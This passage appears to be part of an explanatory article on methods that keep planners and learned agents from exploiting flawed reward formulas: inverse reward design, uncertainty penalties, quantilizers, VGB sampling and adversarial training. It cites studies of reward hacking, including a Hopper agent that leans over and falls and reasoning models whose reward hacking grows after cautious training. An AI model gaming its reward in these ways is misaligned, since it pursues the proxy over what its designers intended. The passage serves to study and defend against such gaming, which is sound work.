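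That belief helps only if the planner is risk-averse. Suppose Alice assigns a cost of 1 to a square of dirt, and the robot thinks her cost for a square of lava is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5, where −5 means she would be glad to see the robot cross it. The direct path crosses 6 squares of dirt and 4 of lava, while the detour crosses 16 squares of dirt.

| Charge for lava | Direct path | Detour |
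|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | 16 |
| 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 26 | 16 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 16 |
| Worst of the three | 26 | 16 |

A planner that minimises the average cost goes through the lava, as it would if it took Alice's formula literally, while one that minimises the worst-case cost takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a baseline, because two reward functions can rank every plan identically and still differ by a constant, which would affect which one counts as the worst. In an initial comparison, measuring each plan against typical behaviour on the trial map worked best. Taking the worst case separately for each square also worked better than taking it for the whole path. The robot considers only a sample of possible reward functions, and the sample may not include one that gives every terrain its worst weight.

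In the main experiments, where lava covered 5% of each new map, the robot that inferred Alice's wishes entered lava less often than one that took her reward literally. This held even when the robot had only 50 raw sensor values for each square and none of them identified lava. In another test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, though the two had always agreed before. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method had most trouble when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava "target" before the inference began.

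This approach would help if the delivery robot's designers had tested the robot only in an empty building, because their formula would then be no evidence about people. The approach could do harm if they had tested the robot among people with a collision penalty of 100 and hadn't noticed the near misses, because the robot would infer from its own use of the corridor that they accept the risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect it will have to ask its designer questions. The robot must also initially give some probability to a reward close to the true one. The experiments used simple weighted sums and simulated designers, so they don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real people make.

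*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. It trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. In principle, a harm that never occurs in ordinary behaviour doesn't affect the correlation, so the set can include rewards that penalize it severely, just as Alice's formula is compatible with any penalty for lava. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the agent learn less from a reward in situations where the reward is likely to be wrong. The true reward isn't available for comparison, so such a method needs some other sign of error.

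### A charge for uncertainty

Disagreement between models is the usual sign. Engineers train several world models from different random starting points and measure the spread, u, of their predictions for each plan. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × u,

where λ sets the price of uncertainty. In the canteen, suppose all the models predict a cost of 60 for the lift, while their predictions for the wet ramp average 40 with a spread of 4. The planner switches to the lift once λ is above 5.

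Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use this penalty to train policies inside a learned model, working only from recorded data. In terms of reward, the agent maximises r − λu. They prove that with a suitable λ and u, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its return in reality:

1. The gap between the two returns without the penalty is the sum of the model's errors at each step, weighted by how much each error changes the reward still to come.
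2. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the reward still to come is at most r_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let u be at least the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of all possible next states. One step's error then changes the return by at most γ × r_max/(1 − γ) × u.
3. Setting λ to γ × r_max/(1 − γ) and subtracting λu at every step therefore removes at least as much as the model could have overstated.

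The guarantee requires a large penalty even for small model errors. With r_max at 1 and γ at 0.99, λ is 99. If the model assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next state, u is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.99, nearly all the reward the agent could earn in that step. The proof also assumes that u never understates the error, but in practice MOPO estimates u from the variance its models predict. It still beat earlier methods on a standard set of tasks.

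The proof compares two worlds with the same reward function, so it doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out. At the café, every model correctly predicts that the robot will go up the ramp in 40 seconds without breaking a glass. Their predictions agree, so u is zero and the ramp's cost stays at 40 whatever λ is. Measuring disagreement between several learned scorers wouldn't help either if none of their training examples counted the harm.

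### How good are the estimates?

Even where the penalty applies, someone has to choose λ. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) tried different values for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. When λ was 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards inside the model but failed badly outside it, and the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. At 2 or more, the policy was too cautious. A value in between worked well, and the team ran a policy trained this way on a real robot.

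*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the uncertainty estimates in the code released for this project. Over 100-step forecasts, the estimated spread ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the spread and the actual error. But the spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors fell within it, compared with the roughly 68% expected if it were an accurate standard deviation.

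One cause is that the code averages the five models' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them, so they start every step from the same prediction, even when it has drifted far from reality. Letting each model continue from its own prediction raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%. The five models also share part of one network, so their predictions can differ only over information that this part passes on.

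A larger λ can compensate for a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor changes with the length of the forecast. Singh didn't train a policy, so the test doesn't show how much this affects behaviour. It also covers only one robot with one gait.

The models in an ensemble can also agree when they are wrong. Every model trained on the faulty data from Tian and colleagues' Wall task would learn the same mistake, which may be why penalising disagreement helped less there than the round-trip check did.

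Another problem is that u can mix two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from having too little training data, and the other from randomness in the world, as with a dice roll. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted the penalty as a measure of the first, the second or both. Penalizing randomness can count the same risk twice. The corridor's cost already includes 10 for a 2% chance of a collision, but even a perfect model couldn't predict whether one will happen, so u could add a second penalty for the same risk.

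This caution reduces performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the recorded data include expert behaviour. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the penalty needs careful tuning and may restrict exploration if the agent keeps learning in the real world. It proposes training several policies with different levels of caution and choosing between them based on the state.

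*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then keep learning while in use. It finds that cautious training in the first stage, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, can amplify reward hacking in the second. Researchers usually assume that such training makes a model safer later.

### Picking from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to limit the damage from errors that nobody has found. It needs a trusted distribution D over plans, such as the probability that a careful person would choose each one. The planner then does the following.

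1. Rank the plans by predicted cost.
2. Keep the lowest-cost plans that together make up a fraction q of D.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

When q is 1, the planner imitates the trusted distribution D. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an ordinary planner that considers only plans with nonzero probability under D.

The bound on harm takes one line to prove. Let H(a) be the harm done by plan a, which is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Discarding plans and scaling up the rest multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Therefore

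expected harm = Σ Q(a)H(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] H(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D.

If 0.1% of the trusted plans are harmful and q is 0.1, the chance of harm is at most 1%. For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely plans and 10 are harmful, the quantilizer keeps 1,000. The chance of picking a harmful plan reaches 1% if all 10 are among those kept. An ordinary planner would pick a harmful plan every time if one of the 10 had the lowest predicted cost.

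| Fraction kept, q | Chance of harm is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

The proof doesn't use the cost formula, so the bound holds whether the formula omits the harm, the planner underestimates it or the world model mispredicts it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits harm to this degree. A strategy that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as D does could exceed the limit if the harm came from that plan.

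Planners that compare random samples can get a similar bound. If a planner draws n plans from D and carries out the one with the lowest cost, the chance that it picks a harmful plan is at most n times the chance for a single draw, because it can pick one only if at least one of the n is harmful. With ten draws, the bound is 1% again. The cross-entropy method loses this protection after its first round, because it then samples from a new bell curve fitted to the lowest-cost plans instead of from D.

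### Where does a trusted distribution come from?

A quantilizer usually chooses from recordings of people doing the task. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption behind this, that teachers may forget to mention some failures in the reward but shouldn't often commit those failures themselves. But suppose 20% of recorded drivers speed and the cost formula counts only travel time. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the lowest-cost tenth of recordings, which may all be of speeding drivers, so it would always speed. The bound allows this because it only limits speeding to ten times the recorded rate, and ten times 20% is more than 100%.

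*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on whether the formula omits good effects. If the omitted effects can only make a plan worse, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If they can be good without limit, a few excellent demonstrations can offset terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer may pick only the terrible ones. Quantilizing then has no guarantee, though imitating the demonstrations still does.

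Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, playing a pinball game, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot should hop forward. Hopper's reward measured how far the robot leaned forward, so an agent trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, ordinary optimisation earned a high reward but did poorly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better at it. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better on Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

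The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball, so it did not cover the success on Hopper. The quantilizers were also approximate, because each was a network trained to imitate the best recorded attempts.

The bound applies to whole plans. If a planner instead picks from the best tenth at each step, it can make a given three-step plan up to 1,000 times as likely as under D. A reply to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* similarly argues that chaining together 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, soon leads to situations people have never been in.

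Harm also adds up over repeated use. A robot with a 1% chance of causing harm per delivery would cause harm about 10 times in 1,000 deliveries, compared with about once for the people it learned from. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a different bound for long tasks. Suppose an agent can maintain an average observed reward of δ by visiting certain states, and some of those states are corrupt, meaning that their true reward is zero. If it chooses suitably at random between policies that visit different groups of these states, its average true reward is at least

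δ × (1 − share of those states that are corrupt).

With 5 corrupt states among 100, it keeps at least 95% of δ. But δ may be small, because an agent typically can't spend much time in high-reward states.

A quantilizer also can never choose a plan that has zero probability under D, however good the plan is. That is a small loss for a delivery robot, because people already know sensible routes across a building. It matters more when designers want a plan nobody has thought of.

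### Going back on a bad step

For a language model, the trusted distribution can be the model's own unguided writing. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, try to sample each complete answer y with probability

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × τ(y),

where π_ref(y) is the chance that the model writes y unaided and τ(y) is a weight for its quality. If τ is 1 for the best-scoring tenth of answers and 0 for the rest, this is a quantilizer with q at 0.1.

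The simplest way to sample is to write complete answers and reject the bad ones, but that can take far too long. In one of the paper's examples, the answers are random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. Fewer than one in 10¹⁷ strings of 100 letters qualifies. A scorer for unfinished answers makes sampling much easier because the system can weight each next letter by its score. If the score is exactly the average τ of all the ways the model might continue, the finished strings follow π*.

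Small errors in the score can build up, though. Suppose the system should write "a" and "b" equally often, but the scorer rates a string 10% too high whenever its last letter is "a". The system then writes "a" about 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters will have about 5,238 a's, while correct sampling would give 5,000, plus or minus about 50. Almost every string of this length will therefore have too many a's.

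The paper's remedy, VGB, is a random walk over unfinished answers. At each point the system may add a step or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores and the language model. Beam search cannot erase steps. If an unfinished answer scores 0.9 but its continuations average only 0.1, VGB erases the last step nine times out of ten. Even a scorer that detects each mistake one step late becomes useful.

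With these probabilities, the complete answers the walk visits follow π* exactly in the long run, even if the scores for unfinished answers are wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for a broad class of scoring errors, the results don't get worse as answers get longer. In tests that included writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods did. VGB uses extra computation on steps it later erases.

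VGB and the quantilizer guard against different errors. VGB corrects mistakes in the scores of unfinished answers, but it relies on τ to score finished ones. If τ doesn't penalize a harm, VGB will sample harmful answers according to τ, just as it does harmless ones. A quantilizer limits how often harmful answers appear, provided the language model seldom writes them on its own.

### Training on plans that fool the model

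Engineers can also try to remove the errors that a planner exploits. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which compared two planners in a maze, also tests two ways to retrain the gradient-based planner's world model.

In the first, the planner makes a plan for a recorded start and goal, a simulator carries it out, and the world model trains on what happened. If the planner found a sequence of actions that the model overrates, the model should learn the true result.

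The second method, adversarial training, needs no simulator. It takes a recorded state z, action a and next state z′, and looks for small changes to z and a that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. The model f then trains to reduce this worst-case error:

minimise the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum is over small changes δ_z and δ_a. This smooths out the predicted cost, so that tiny adjustments to a plan no longer produce large false improvements.

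The table shows the percentage of problems solved with replanning. The last column is for the cross-entropy method with the original model.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on its own plans | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | Not tested | 76 | 66 |

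Training on the planner's own plans improved only the maze results and didn't shrink the gap between predicted and simulated outcomes. The researchers conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work. Adversarial training did shrink the gap, and let the gradient planner match or beat the cross-entropy method on these four tasks in less than a tenth of the time.

Adversarial training may have drawbacks. Changes that are too large make performance worse, so engineers have to tune their size. In an earlier version of the results, the cross-entropy planner's success on Wall after adversarial training fell from 74% to 30% without replanning but rose from 82% to 94% with replanning.

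The training target may also be a problem for safety. The model learns to predict the recorded result for slightly altered actions, so it learns that small changes hardly matter, though they can matter a great deal near a kerb or a pedestrian. The experiments measured whether the agent reached its goal, so they don't show whether smoothing hides such dangers.

### Which failure does each method address?

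The café, the hotel and the canteen each needed a different repair, and most of these methods help with only some of them.

| Method | Harm missing from the formula (café) | Harm estimated too low (hotel) | Wrong prediction of events (canteen) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Helps if the trials never included the harm and the robot can sense it | Helps in unfamiliar cases | No help | Avoids good surprises too |
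| Uncertainty penalty | No help | Helps if several scorers disagree | Helps if several models disagree | Too much caution when λ is high |
| Quantilizer | Limits harm to 1/q times the trusted rate | Same limit | Same limit | Gives up unusual good plans |
| VGB | No help | Corrects scores of unfinished answers | No help | Extra computation |
| Adversarial training | No help | No help | Helps with errors that small changes to a plan can exploit | Retraining and tuning |

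Only inverse reward design and the quantilizer would help in the café example. Inverse reward design would work if no wheelchair user had been on the ramp during the trials. The robot would then avoid the ramp whenever it detected a wheelchair user there, but it might also avoid anyone with a pram, even if there was room to pass.

The quantilizer doesn't depend on that kind of luck in the trials, but its protection is weak. If waiters force a wheelchair user to back down on 0.2% of their trips, a robot with q set to 0.1 could do so up to ten times as often, or on 2% of its trips. A robot making 200 trips a day could therefore do this up to four times daily.

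A quantilizer's bound on harm holds no matter how badly it ranks the plans, so designers can combine it with the other methods. They could rank plans by a cost that includes a penalty for uncertainty, or by the worst case over several possible rewards. If that ranking is good, most harmful plans will fall outside the best tenth, and harm will be much rarer than the bound allows.
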